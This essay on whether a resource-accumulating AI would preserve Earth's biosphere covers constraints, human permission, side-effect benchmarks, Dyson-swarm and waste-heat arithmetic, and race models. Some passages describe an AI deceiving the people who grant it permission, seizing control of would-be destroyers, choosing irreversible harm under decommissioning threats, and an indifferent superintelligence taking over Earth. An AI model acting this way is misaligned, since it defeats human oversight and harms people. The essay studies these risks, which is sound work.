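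The rule must also specify whose actions it covers. "Do not destroy the biosphere" lets the AI stand by while a rival destroys it, but "Make sure that nobody destroys the biosphere" could give the AI a reason to take control of everybody who might.

Current training methods may also be unable to produce a true constraint. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) uses *boundary trading* to describe a system that trades off a value that should be an absolute limit against its other goals, and presents this as a structural failure of systems built on optimization. That seems too sweeping, because engineers can run a separate program that rejects any plan that breaks a limit. But the AI would then have a reason to look for plans that the program wrongly approves, so the program has to make very few mistakes.

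### A need for human permission

Another approach is to let the AI change protected places only if humans agree. This helps when nobody can list in advance everything that matters, because people can look at an actual proposal and notice what the rule left out. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's work, mentions related research on *corrigibility*, which aims to make an AI accept correction from its operators even when its goals are wrong.

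Requiring permission protects the biosphere only if the AI asks for it honestly. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a resource is anything that makes further actions possible, so a signature that lets the AI use a forest is a resource. An AI that wants the forest therefore has a reason to get the signature in the easiest way, which could be to mislead the person who signs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note, following earlier work by Soares and colleagues, that an AI with a badly specified goal could have an incentive to deceive or manipulate its operators.

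Asking honestly for approval slows an AI's growth. As a toy example, suppose its industry doubles every twelve months, and waiting for approval adds one month to every doubling. After ten years, the industry will be about 59% as large as it would have been without the wait. The delay also gives the people who grant permission a reason to stop reading the proposals carefully. Or they could knowingly approve the loss of a forest because they fear a rival. The forest would then be lost even though the AI's goals had worked as intended.

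A sensible design would combine these approaches. It would use constraints to prevent irreversible losses, such as extinctions, require the AI to get permission before changing those constraints, and use weights for the ordinary damage that any construction does. The constraints could be the standards for temperature, water and habitat described earlier. This design still depends on the AI actually treating irreversible losses differently from ordinary ones.

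### Early experiments on side effects

In 2017 a team at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, an early set of tests for this kind of behaviour in simple environments made of squares. In one, a box stands between the agent and its destination. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The team's standard learning agents were rewarded only for reaching the destination quickly, and they pushed the box into the corner.

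Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a remedy called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent keeps its main goal but loses points whenever an action, compared with doing nothing, changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals. Trapping a box makes some of those goals impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route even if nobody has told it that boxes matter. Turner's group later tried the method in SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Agents trained with the penalty disturbed fewer patterns unrelated to their task.

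This remedy is awkward for an AI that accumulates resources, because the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that built a thousand power stations would greatly increase its ability to achieve almost anything, and would be penalized even if it never harmed a living thing. A careful AI needs a narrower rule that lets it gain power without harming the biosphere.

### Language models that manage a stock over time

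Later experiments used language models, which have already learned about overfishing in training but may not keep applying that knowledge through a long series of decisions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model and task. At each step, the model received a few numbers, chose how much to harvest or consume, and then received the result and a reward.

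In the sustainability task, two models each harvested food from a stock that regrew. One let the stock grow to its maximum and then harvested less than it could have. The other took too much and slowed the regrowth, but never emptied the stock. Both did poorly on the task, though neither caused the irreversible loss that matters most for a biosphere.

The models did worse when they had to keep two quantities near their targets at once. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began to increase its consumption of one quantity from 15 units in increments of five, and by step 99 it was consuming 325 at a time. That quantity was then 10,984 above its target, although the random disturbances in the excerpts that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print never exceeded 7. In another trial, the same model managed both quantities well for about 40 steps, then began to push one up and finished 227 above the target.

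Another task had two goals with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to divide ten units fairly evenly between them. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten into the first goal from step 11 on and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggest that training may combine different goals linearly, with no diminishing returns, so that pursuing one goal alone looks good enough. They also suspect that models imitate their own recent actions, which would explain why a model rarely recovers once it starts to go wrong. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The two models they tested are small and date from 2024, and the published tables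 show selected failures instead of failure rates, so the results show one way a system can fail but are weak evidence of how often current systems do.

Groups of models can also destroy a resource they share. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents gathered apples that regrew more slowly as the agents picked more, and they consistently used up the apples before step 250. Human groups played a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, and kept the orchard going, apparently by leaving at least one apple on each tree.

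*Theory of Scene* (2026) examines how collapses happen in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. Its experiments ran for 120 rounds instead of the usual 12. In one group that collapsed, the agents had been harvesting almost exactly the sustainable half of the fish. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole stock among themselves, and nearly all the fish were gone.

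A small error rate is much worse for an irreversible resource than for one that people can replace. In a toy calculation, a system that avoids a fatal mistake in 99% of rounds has only a 30% chance of getting through 120 rounds. To have a 99% chance, it could make a fatal mistake in no more than about one round in 12,000. This risk is easy to miss in an average score, because a run with 119 good rounds and one fatal one still scores almost perfectly.

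The most successful agents in the same experiment used a coordination method also called Theory of Scene. They kept the fishery at full capacity almost to the end and then fished it out. This was the right move under the rules because the agents knew when the game would finish and the fish had no value afterwards. Competent management is therefore no sign that an AI values what it manages, and this also applies to soils and fisheries that an AI protects only for their usefulness.

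### Irreversible choices under pressure

The most direct test uses single decisions rather than long runs. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave language models 40 scenarios at each of six levels of pressure. Each scenario required an operational decision and had at least one option that served everybody's interests. In 22 of the scenarios, at least one option caused irreversible harm for a short-term gain, and they counted how often a model chose such an option.

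The researchers started with an open model, Qwen3-30B, and trained three versions of it further on texts about decisions that benefit humans, the biosphere and AI together. The texts included 198 World Bank project evaluations they had adapted. The table gives the share of irreversible options chosen by the original model and by the versions with the lightest and heaviest training.

| Pressure on the model | Original model | Lightest training | Heaviest training |
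|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A performance target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One metric as the sole goal | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| A threat of decommissioning | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 23% |
| Maximum pressure | 77% | 5% | 32% |

The original model looks entirely safe in the first two rows. A developer who tested it only under mild conditions would have no warning of its behaviour in the last two, which more closely resemble a race. A modest amount of training greatly improved its behaviour, and the trained versions still went ahead in all 16 extra scenarios where going ahead was correct.

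Surprisingly, the heaviest training protected the asset least. Northen and Wang found the same order when the models could reason in writing before answering, but the evidence for this order is thin. They ran each test only once, and the outcome of a single scenario changes a result by almost five percentage points. Changing only the version of the software that ran the original model moved its average across the pressure levels from 25% to about 20%, and the averages of the trained versions differ by only eight points. The gap between the original model and the trained ones is much larger, so it is more convincing.

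Whoever writes an AI's instructions may also be able to remove much of the protection that its developers put in. Northen and Wang told the models to use warm language about sustainability but let the near-term business figure decide. The original model then chose the irreversible option in 91% of cases with no other pressure. The lightly trained version's average rate rose only from 0.4% to 7%, but the heavily trained version's rose from 9% to 60%.

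Average scores ranged from 0% to 93% across 21 models available through commercial interfaces. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0%. Northen and Wang warn that Claude models helped write the scenarios, which may have given that family an advantage. They add that a model could score zero either because it firmly values living things or because the test wasn't hard enough to make it fail.

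Each scenario in the main test has an option that is good for everybody. The test therefore leaves out the hardest case for a careful accumulator, where the AI must give up growth to keep a forest. Northen and Wang also wrote 64 scenarios in which helping humans, the biosphere or AI meant harming one of the others. In these, the lightly trained version made the choice they counted as harmful 31% of the time without pressure and 38% at maximum pressure. The heavily trained version reached 52%. These figures may not all represent harm to nature, because Northen and Wang have not yet worked out which interest the models sacrificed for which.

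Another possible safeguard is to teach models that living things are useful. *Bioalignment* (2026), earlier work by the same researchers, used 50 prompts to measure how much success models expected from biological and synthetic solutions to technical problems. It found that training on a few million words of text could make a small model lean more toward biology. The researchers speculate that this leaning might act as a "soft constraint" that favours preserving living systems, but they do not know whether it affects real decisions. Even if it does, it would protect the biosphere only for its usefulness.

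## What preservation costs once industry has moved into space

An AI that preserves the biosphere has to give something up, whatever its reason for valuing it. The amount is easiest to calculate for a late stage, when most factories and power stations are already in space and no rival is competing for the same resources. At that stage, the AI has to build around one small planet. It mainly loses the use of the sunlight and rock it sets aside, plus whatever time it takes to work around the Earth.

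### The Earth's share of sunlight and matter

By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth intercepts a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With R = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

The Earth's share of the Solar System's matter is larger, at about 0.2% of the mass outside the Sun. Jupiter and Saturn have most of the rest, but they are largely hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. The Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that leaves the whole planet alone gives up a larger share of the useful matter than 0.2%.

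Among the rocky planets, Earth's material takes the most energy to remove. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, compared with nine for Mercury. An AI would therefore have good reason to start with Mercury even if it didn't care about Earth.

### Turning Mercury into solar collectors

The best-known plan for doing this comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper meant to show that a civilization like ours could send probes to other galaxies. The energy would come from a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun, in this case at about Mercury's distance. A sphere around the Sun at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that sphere, would supply 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

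The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine rock, launch it into space and make it into more solar collectors, which beam power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight caught becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

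The process is fast because, by a rough calculation on these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in five years for nearly 700 more. If all the material lifted in each five-year round is made into working collectors by the end of that round, six rounds are enough to cover the sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They add that the details matter little as long as collectors can power the production of more collectors.

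Their swarm has enough mirrors to cover the whole sphere around the Sun, so unless it left a gap for the Earth, almost no direct sunlight would reach the planet. People would notice little for most of the project, and then daylight would fade within a few years. Heat from the swarm might keep the planet from freezing, but plants cannot live on heat radiation.

### How large a gap the Earth needs

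If the Sun were a point, a hole that followed the Earth would take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm, the same share as the Earth takes of the sunlight. A fixed open band that left the Earth in sunlight all year would have to be as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. Light reaches every place on the sunlit side of the Earth from every part of the Sun's disc, so the beam that must stay clear is wide at the Sun and narrows to the width of the Earth. If S is the Sun's radius, the beam's radius at distance r from the Sun is

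S(1 − r/d) + R(r/d).

At Mercury's distance, r/d is 0.387 and the radius is about 429,000 km, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

| Gap at Mercury's distance | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real size |
|---|---|---|
| Hole that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fixed band, open all year | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |

The hole lets through about 30,000 times as much light as reaches the Earth. Collectors further out can catch the light that misses the Earth, and with enough of them, the permanent loss falls back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

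Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice, unless engines or the pressure of sunlight hold the collector off its natural path. Collectors would therefore pass through the fixed band, and each would have to turn edge-on to the Sun whenever it came within about 0.4 degrees of the plane.

Collectors that can turn to let sunlight through can also make the moving hole, by turning only when the Earth is behind them. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that such a gap is possible but not easy to set up, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance, a collector in the Earth's plane would overtake the Earth every 116 days and take up to seven hours to cross the hole.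 Turning aside for that long seems a modest demand on machines that have already dismantled a planet.

The AI would have to maintain the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth for as long as the swarm exists. If one collector in a hundred jammed while facing the Sun, Earth would lose about 1% of its sunlight and cool by roughly 0.7 °C, before counting any further effects on the climate.

The best design also depends on what people want preserved. Keeping the Moon lit as well as the Earth takes only 7% more light. Keeping the stars visible is harder, because collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would block them. An AI that kept the night sky clear would lose most of the sunlight that passed through the gap, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's total output for a moving hole or 0.7% for a fixed band. Even the larger loss is smaller than the 1% set-aside that barely changed the careful side's share in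 the earlier toy contest.

### The heat from the swarm

Even with a gap of the right size, the swarm's waste heat could leave the Earth far too hot. A swarm as a whole must give off all the energy it uses as waste heat, unless it sends some away in another form, such as radio waves (*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, 2023). A swarm inside the Earth's orbit that radiated evenly in all directions would send the Earth about as much power in infrared as the planet now gets from the Sun. Sunlight would still arrive through the gap, so the total would double. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so the Earth's would rise by about 19%, or around 50 °C.

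If Anyone Builds It likewise warns that the infrared would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. The AI could keep the radiators edge-on to the Earth, or put a reflective screen between the Earth and the swarm, with a hole in the middle for sunlight. In a toy estimate, a screen 1.5 million km from the Earth would need a radius of about 630,000 km to hide a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Its area would be only about 1/34,000 of the swarm's. The screen would also need constant steering, because its outer parts would not naturally keep pace with the Earth.

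Solar cells work badly when hot, so they need a different layout. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that only a sphere extending beyond the Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue. Given the material available in the Solar System, he proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. Warming close to that limit would be a disaster for many ecosystems, and Peters accepts that the Earth would need some form of temperature control.

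Keeping the heat away from Earth probably costs more than leaving Earth its share of the light. That share can be calculated from geometry, but the cost of keeping the heat away depends on engineering that nobody has tried. If the screen is a fair guide, it is still a small fraction of the cost of the swarm.

### What a delay costs when there is no rival

Building around the Earth might also delay the start of the AI's expansion. Even without a rival, a delay would leave fewer galaxies within its reach, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that something leaving now at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. The reachable volume of space shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, which puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

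The first three rows below apply Ord's yearly rate to short delays, and the others are his own figures.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.000000002% |
| One year | 0.00000002% |
| 31 years, the time needed to dismantle Mercury | 0.0000006% |
| One million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| One billion years | 20% |

The proportions are much the same for any travel speed above 2% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord cautions that the limits would need recalculating if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating.

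Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It puts the loss at well under one billionth of long-run resources, which is consistent with Ord's rate. Preserving a functioning biosphere could cause a longer delay than keeping people alive, but even a thousand-year delay would reduce long-run resources by only about one part in five million.

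Redwood Research also suggests that the slowdown matters more than the resources that humans use up, and Ord's figures confirm this. All the sunlight reaching Earth is about five parts in 10³⁰ of the starlight within reach, while delaying expansion into space by one second loses about a trillion times as much. An AI that cares about distant galaxies should therefore worry far more about whether sparing the Earth delays its first probes than about the sunlight it gives up.

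The gap in the swarm would barely delay the launch of probes. In the slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's main scenarios, the swarm uses all its power for six hours to launch about 1.5 billion probes at 80% of the speed of light. Giving up the Earth's share of the light would lengthen the launch by about ten microseconds, or about two and a half minutes if the swarm gave up a fixed band of 0.7% instead.

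An AI without a rival has so little to lose from delay that it can be slow and careful. Ord notes that a year's delay is worth it if it improves the chance of reaching the launch, or the quality of what follows, by even one part in five billion. This assumes that a benefit is worth as much later as it is now. People waiting for a cure would disagree, and an agent that valued everything 5% less for each year of waiting would lose about 5% from a year's delay instead of one part in five billion.

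### Why an indifferent AI might still refuse to pay

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligent AI with no interest in living things would not leave the Earth alone just because the Solar System is large. He compares the AI to the businessman Bernard Arnault. By giving up the Earth's sunlight, the AI would lose the same fraction of its income as Arnault would lose of his $170 billion fortune by giving away $77, yet Arnault does not hand $77 to anyone who asks. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

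The online supplement to his book with Soares makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones. Keeping one in the house would take almost no money or effort, but hardly anybody does it. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, and an AI would supply that power only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with it. Preserving the biosphere would take much more power, since the sunlight that falls on the Earth carries about 200,000 times as much.

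One reply is that humans could trade with the AI for their sunlight. The principle of comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky answers that the principle assumes that both sides continue to exist, and does not show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. To earn their sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light, which seems unlikely. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many of them the work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

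A stronger reply is that the AI might care about humans slightly, and that this might be enough for it to preserve Earth if doing so takes only a tiny share of its resources. Christiano has made this argument, and the researcher Carl Shulman largely accepts it. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay complains that the essay ignores it, and notes that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. Another adds that humans would be asking only to keep something they already have, not for a gift.

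Others answer that an AI might care about the Earth a little, but not enough to spare it. Suppose, as a toy example, that an AI would give up one trillionth of the reachable galaxies to keep the Earth as it is. At Ord's rate, it would accept a delay of just under two days, so it would refuse if sparing the Earth took a month. A commenter under Soares's earlier essay *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that the views held at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, imply a delay of hours or days rather than months, though the commenter finds those views implausible. If those views are right, the very fast growth that makes such an AI so dangerous also reduces how much it would lose by sparing the Earth.

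An AI that cared enough about people to preserve them might still not keep the biosphere. The commenter who cited Christiano concedes that storing scanned minds would take far fewer resources than preserving the physical Earth. An AI that wanted to do humans a small favour could therefore meet the loosest requirement by storing their scanned minds, and use the planet for something else.

Yudkowsky's argument seems right about an AI that is completely indifferent, and the replies succeed only if the AI cares at least a little. But the dispute is about whether an AI would be willing to give up the resources needed to preserve the Earth, not whether it could spare them. An aligned AI is willing, because the people it works for want the Earth to survive. It would give up only a share of its resources equivalent to $77 out of $170 billion.

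### When more than the Earth has to stay as it is

Preserving the biosphere sacrifices few resources only if the AI may use the rest of the Solar System. A rule against building anything around the Sun would put almost all the local energy out of reach. If the rule let the AI collect only as much sunlight as falls on the Earth, the launch that takes a full swarm six hours would take about 1.5 million years. That delay would lose the AI less than 0.03% of the reachable galaxies if it had no rival, but it would be ruinous against a rival with a full swarm.

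A milder rule might allow collectors but forbid changes to the Sun itself. If Anyone Builds It mentions proposals to lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants, which would waste much less of its energy. Left alone, the Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant, so this rule would give up most of the fuel in the Solar System.

Leaving the Sun alone would not preserve the biosphere forever. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, and in roughly a billion years it will probably make the Earth too hot for most life. A swarm could prevent this by slowly narrowing the gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth. In the very long run, preserving the biosphere is therefore itself a reason to build something between the Earth and the Sun.

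The Moon has about 1% of the Earth's mass, so leaving it whole would only slightly reduce the total material available. It matters more to an industry just leaving the Earth, because it is the nearest large supply of rock and lifting a kilogram off it takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth. An AI could mine the far side if people only want to keep the tides and moonlight, but not if they want the Moon untouched.

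Protecting the other planets would rule out dismantling Mercury, but the AI might still be able to build the swarm from asteroids. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of each collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Enough iron film to cover the whole sphere would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The asteroid belt contains several times that, though the supports and machinery would need more material. Peters's solar cells are much heavier, and his partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, more than 50 times the mass of the belt. How much of the swarm the AI could still build therefore depends on how thin the collectors can be. If the asteroids were off limits too, the AI would have almost nothing left to build with except Earth.

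## What preservation costs while industry is still on Earth

When an aligned AI has only begun to take over production, its factories, power stations and data centres are all on the planet it has to protect, because it has not yet built a swarm of solar collectors in space or mines on Mercury. A rival may also be building on Earth. Earth is a negligible share of the resources an AI could eventually use, but it supplies nearly all the resources available at this stage.

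If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI that cares nothing for people would lose time by leaving Earth's oceans and rock alone, because it starts out on Earth and could boil off the oceans as coolant and turn the rock into probes. How much time it would lose depends on which of Earth's resources runs out first.

### What the Earth has to offer

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times the 2 × 10¹³ watts people now use from all energy sources. Most of that light falls on the sea or warms the air. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates what a stripped-down solar industry would need. His figures imply that panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 300 times current use.

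Other sources could supply more energy. Fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in four million years, if anyone could build the reactors. Coal is also plentiful, but burning it at that scale would wreck the climate long before the coal ran out.

Minerals are a tighter constraint. For 10¹⁵ watts of panels, cables and storage, Binder's design needs 884 million tonnes of copper, and the world's reserves (the deposits worth mining today) come to 980 million. It also needs twice the world's reserves of tin and about 14 times its reserves of iodine. Engineers could get iodine from seawater and redesign the panels to use less of whatever was scarce, so these shortages would probably slow an AI accumulating resources without stopping it. But miners now process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of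 copper, so the copper alone would require digging up some 180 billion tonnes, which matters a great deal if certain places must stay unaltered.

Burning Earth's living things would yield little energy compared with sunlight. All the plants, animals and microbes contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release around 2 × 10²² joules. Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in two days, and its land alone receives that much in about nine. An AI indifferent to the biosphere would therefore have little reason to clear a forest for the wood. It would want the land under the forest, and it would have no reason to keep the air cool enough for trees.

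### How much heat the Earth can take

Nearly all the energy machines use, whether for motion or computation, ends up as heat. Earth loses heat to space almost entirely by infrared radiation, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. This sets a *waste-heat limit*, the amount of power machines can use on Earth before their heat makes the planet unfit for the life people want to preserve.

Suppose people set the limit at 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre and falls on a disc of area πR², and the planet reflects about 30% of it. The Earth therefore absorbs

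0.7 × 1,361 × πR² = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W,

and 1% of this is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc, that comes to 2.4 watts per square metre.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the resulting warming. In slightly different notation, it is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1],

where T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin, or about 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight per square metre, about 238 watts. When Q is 1% of F, the temperature rises by a quarter of one per cent, or 0.7 °C.

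The real figure would be higher, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with published climate simulations of industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The gap would be wider once the oceans had time to respond. Climate scientists' usual central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. At the same rate, 2.4 watts per square metre would add about 1.8 °C.

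The greenhouse gases people have added so far trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, and today's waste heat adds only 0.04. Reaching the 1% limit would nearly double the present disturbance to the climate. Unless the AI also removed carbon dioxide from the air, a 1% limit looks too high to keep the biosphere functioning, even if the surface stayed habitable.

Energy use would reach the limit after about six doublings from today's level, since 2 × 10¹³ W × 2⁶ is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ W. It would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs after about 12.5 doublings from today. The table applies Balbi and Lingam's formula to power levels in this range, assuming no feedbacks and treating all the power as extra heat.

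| Doublings from today | Power in use | Heat per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ W | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C |
| About 6 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 2.4 W | 0.7 °C |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 20 W | 6 °C |
| 12 | 8 × 10¹⁶ W | 160 W | 40 °C |
| About 12.5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 238 W | 54 °C |

Two of these rows are close to thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that depend on one another would die out together. At about 42 °C of warming, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space. An indifferent accumulator could ignore the first threshold. But by the last row, its machines would have to work in air at around 70 °C, so 12.5 doublings is a reasonable guess at where it would have to stop too.

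Solar power seems to offer a way around the limit, because panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by reflecting less sunlight than the ground they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, where panels are perfectly black and efficient, the extra heat is 30% of the power. A careful accumulator could then use about three times as much power, enough for 1.7 more doublings.

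Real panels lose most of this advantage. A black panel that turns a quarter of the light into electricity, on ground that reflected 30%, adds 1.2 watts of heat for every watt of electricity. On darker ground that reflected only 15%, it adds 0.6 watts. By Binder's figures, generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts from solar power would also take a fifth of the Earth's land, about the area of Africa. A careful AI that relied on panels might therefore run short of land it was allowed to cover at about the same time as it reached the heat limit.

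In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman makes a rough estimate of how rich people could become. He suggests that an economy of machines might harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which he describes as close to what the planet could sustain. This range is some 8 to 16 times the 1% limit. Generating that much power with nuclear reactors would warm the Earth by 6 to 11 °C before feedbacks. Even ideal solar panels would warm it by roughly 2 to 3.5 °C.

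### A race in which only one side stops

A toy calculation shows how the waste-heat limit could set back a careful accumulator. Two sides double their industry at the same rate, and both must keep all of it on Earth until industry in space can grow on its own, which happens after N doubling times. The indifferent side keeps doubling throughout, while the careful side reaches the waste-heat limit after six doublings and stops until industry can grow in space. From then on both grow equally fast, so their shares stay fixed.

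If the careful side starts with L times as much industry as its rival, its final share for any N of 6 or more is

L / (L + 2^(N − 6)).

When N is 6, space opens just as the careful side reaches its limit, so restraint loses it no ground. When N is 9, the rival has made three doublings that the careful side missed, so its resources have grown eightfold relative to the careful side's. If the careful side began with a lead of 99 to 1, the ratio is now 99 to 8. If the two began even, the careful side is now behind by 1 to 8.

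The table compares this with two other toy handicaps. In one, the careful side permanently leaves 30% of its resources unused but otherwise grows as fast as its rival. In the other, it grows 5% more slowly until it uses the Sun's full output, about 44 doublings from today, so it completes 41.8 doublings in the time its rival completes 44.

| Handicap of the careful side | Final share from a 99% start | Final share from an even start |
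|---|---|---|
| Stops at 6 doublings, space opens at 6 | 99% | 50% |
| Stops at 6, space opens at 9 | 92.5% | 11% |
| Stops at 6, space opens at 12.5 | 52% | 1% |
| Leaves 30% of resources unused | 98.6% | 41% |
| Grows 5% more slowly for 44 doublings | 95.6% | 18% |

An AI that gives up almost a third of all resources to preserve the biosphere falls behind by only half a doubling. A 5% drag on construction would go unnoticed in the first year, but it sets the AI back by 2.2 doublings. Delaying the move to space from the sixth doubling to the ninth sets it back by three. An aligned AI should therefore be much more willing to leave land alone than to accept a rule that slows every round of construction.

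A side with a large lead loses fairly little by waiting three doublings. After 6.5 doublings, a side that once had 99% of the world's industry has barely more than half. Christiano's rough expectation that protecting people's other interests would be a small burden is right in the first row of the table and badly wrong in the third.

The calculation also ignores the fact that both sides heat the same planet, and including this makes restraint look worse. If the two sides start even and space opens at nine doublings, together they release nearly five times the heat that the limit allows, almost all of it from the rival. The careful side has then given up most of its share of the future and still lost much of the biosphere it was trying to save.

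A 99-to-1 lead helps the careful side for a while. After nine doublings, the small rival uses about a twelfth of the heat allowance, and the careful side could make room by shutting down a similar fraction of its industry. After about 12.5 doublings, the rival alone uses the whole allowance. Restraint by one side can protect the biosphere only while the other side is small, so a limit that binds both would be worth far more than one side's restraint.

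The table shows the shares the careful side would have if nobody fought. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects military strength to depend on industrial capacity, so if the careful side had 11%, a rival with eight times the industry might take that share by force.

### Moving the limit

The choice of 1% affects the result as much as anything about the rival does. Each time people double the heat they will allow, the careful side can double once more. If people wanted only a habitable surface and would accept 6 °C of warming before feedbacks, the careful side could keep going for nine doublings, and a rival would gain nothing from waste heat until after that. Insisting on a functioning biosphere rather than just a habitable planet may therefore give a rival a factor of eight. If people allowed only 0.25%, because the climate is already too warm, the careful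 side would have to stop two doublings earlier than at 1%, and the rival would gain another factor of four.

A careful AI might also block sunlight so that it could release more heat. A screen in space that blocked 1% of sunlight would roughly cancel the warming from the first 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, but it would have to cover at least 1.3 million square kilometres, about the area of Peru. If the AI's heat output then doubled three more times, staying within the original limit would require blocking about 7% of sunlight, which would clearly affect plants. The AI would also need to be able to build on that scale in space, and an AI that could do so may soon be able to move its industry off Earth.

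The careful side's share also depends on how much power the indifferent side can reach. If both sides depended on solar panels on land, even a rival that covered every forest and field would reach only 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, five times what the careful side gets from a fifth of the land. If the two sides started even, the careful side would then end with a 17% share, however long space took to open. The 1% share in the table is possible only if the rival can also fill the seas with panels or build huge numbers of reactors.

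More efficient computers would not close the gap with a rival that also had them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, the 1% limit would allow enough computing to match about 60 trillion brains. People served by a careful accumulator would be extremely rich by present standards, but a rival with the same computers and eight times the power could still run eight times as many minds. Being stalled at the limit does give the careful side a stronger reason to look for ways to save power. If it learned to do twice as much with each watt and kept the method secret, it would recover one of its lost doublings.

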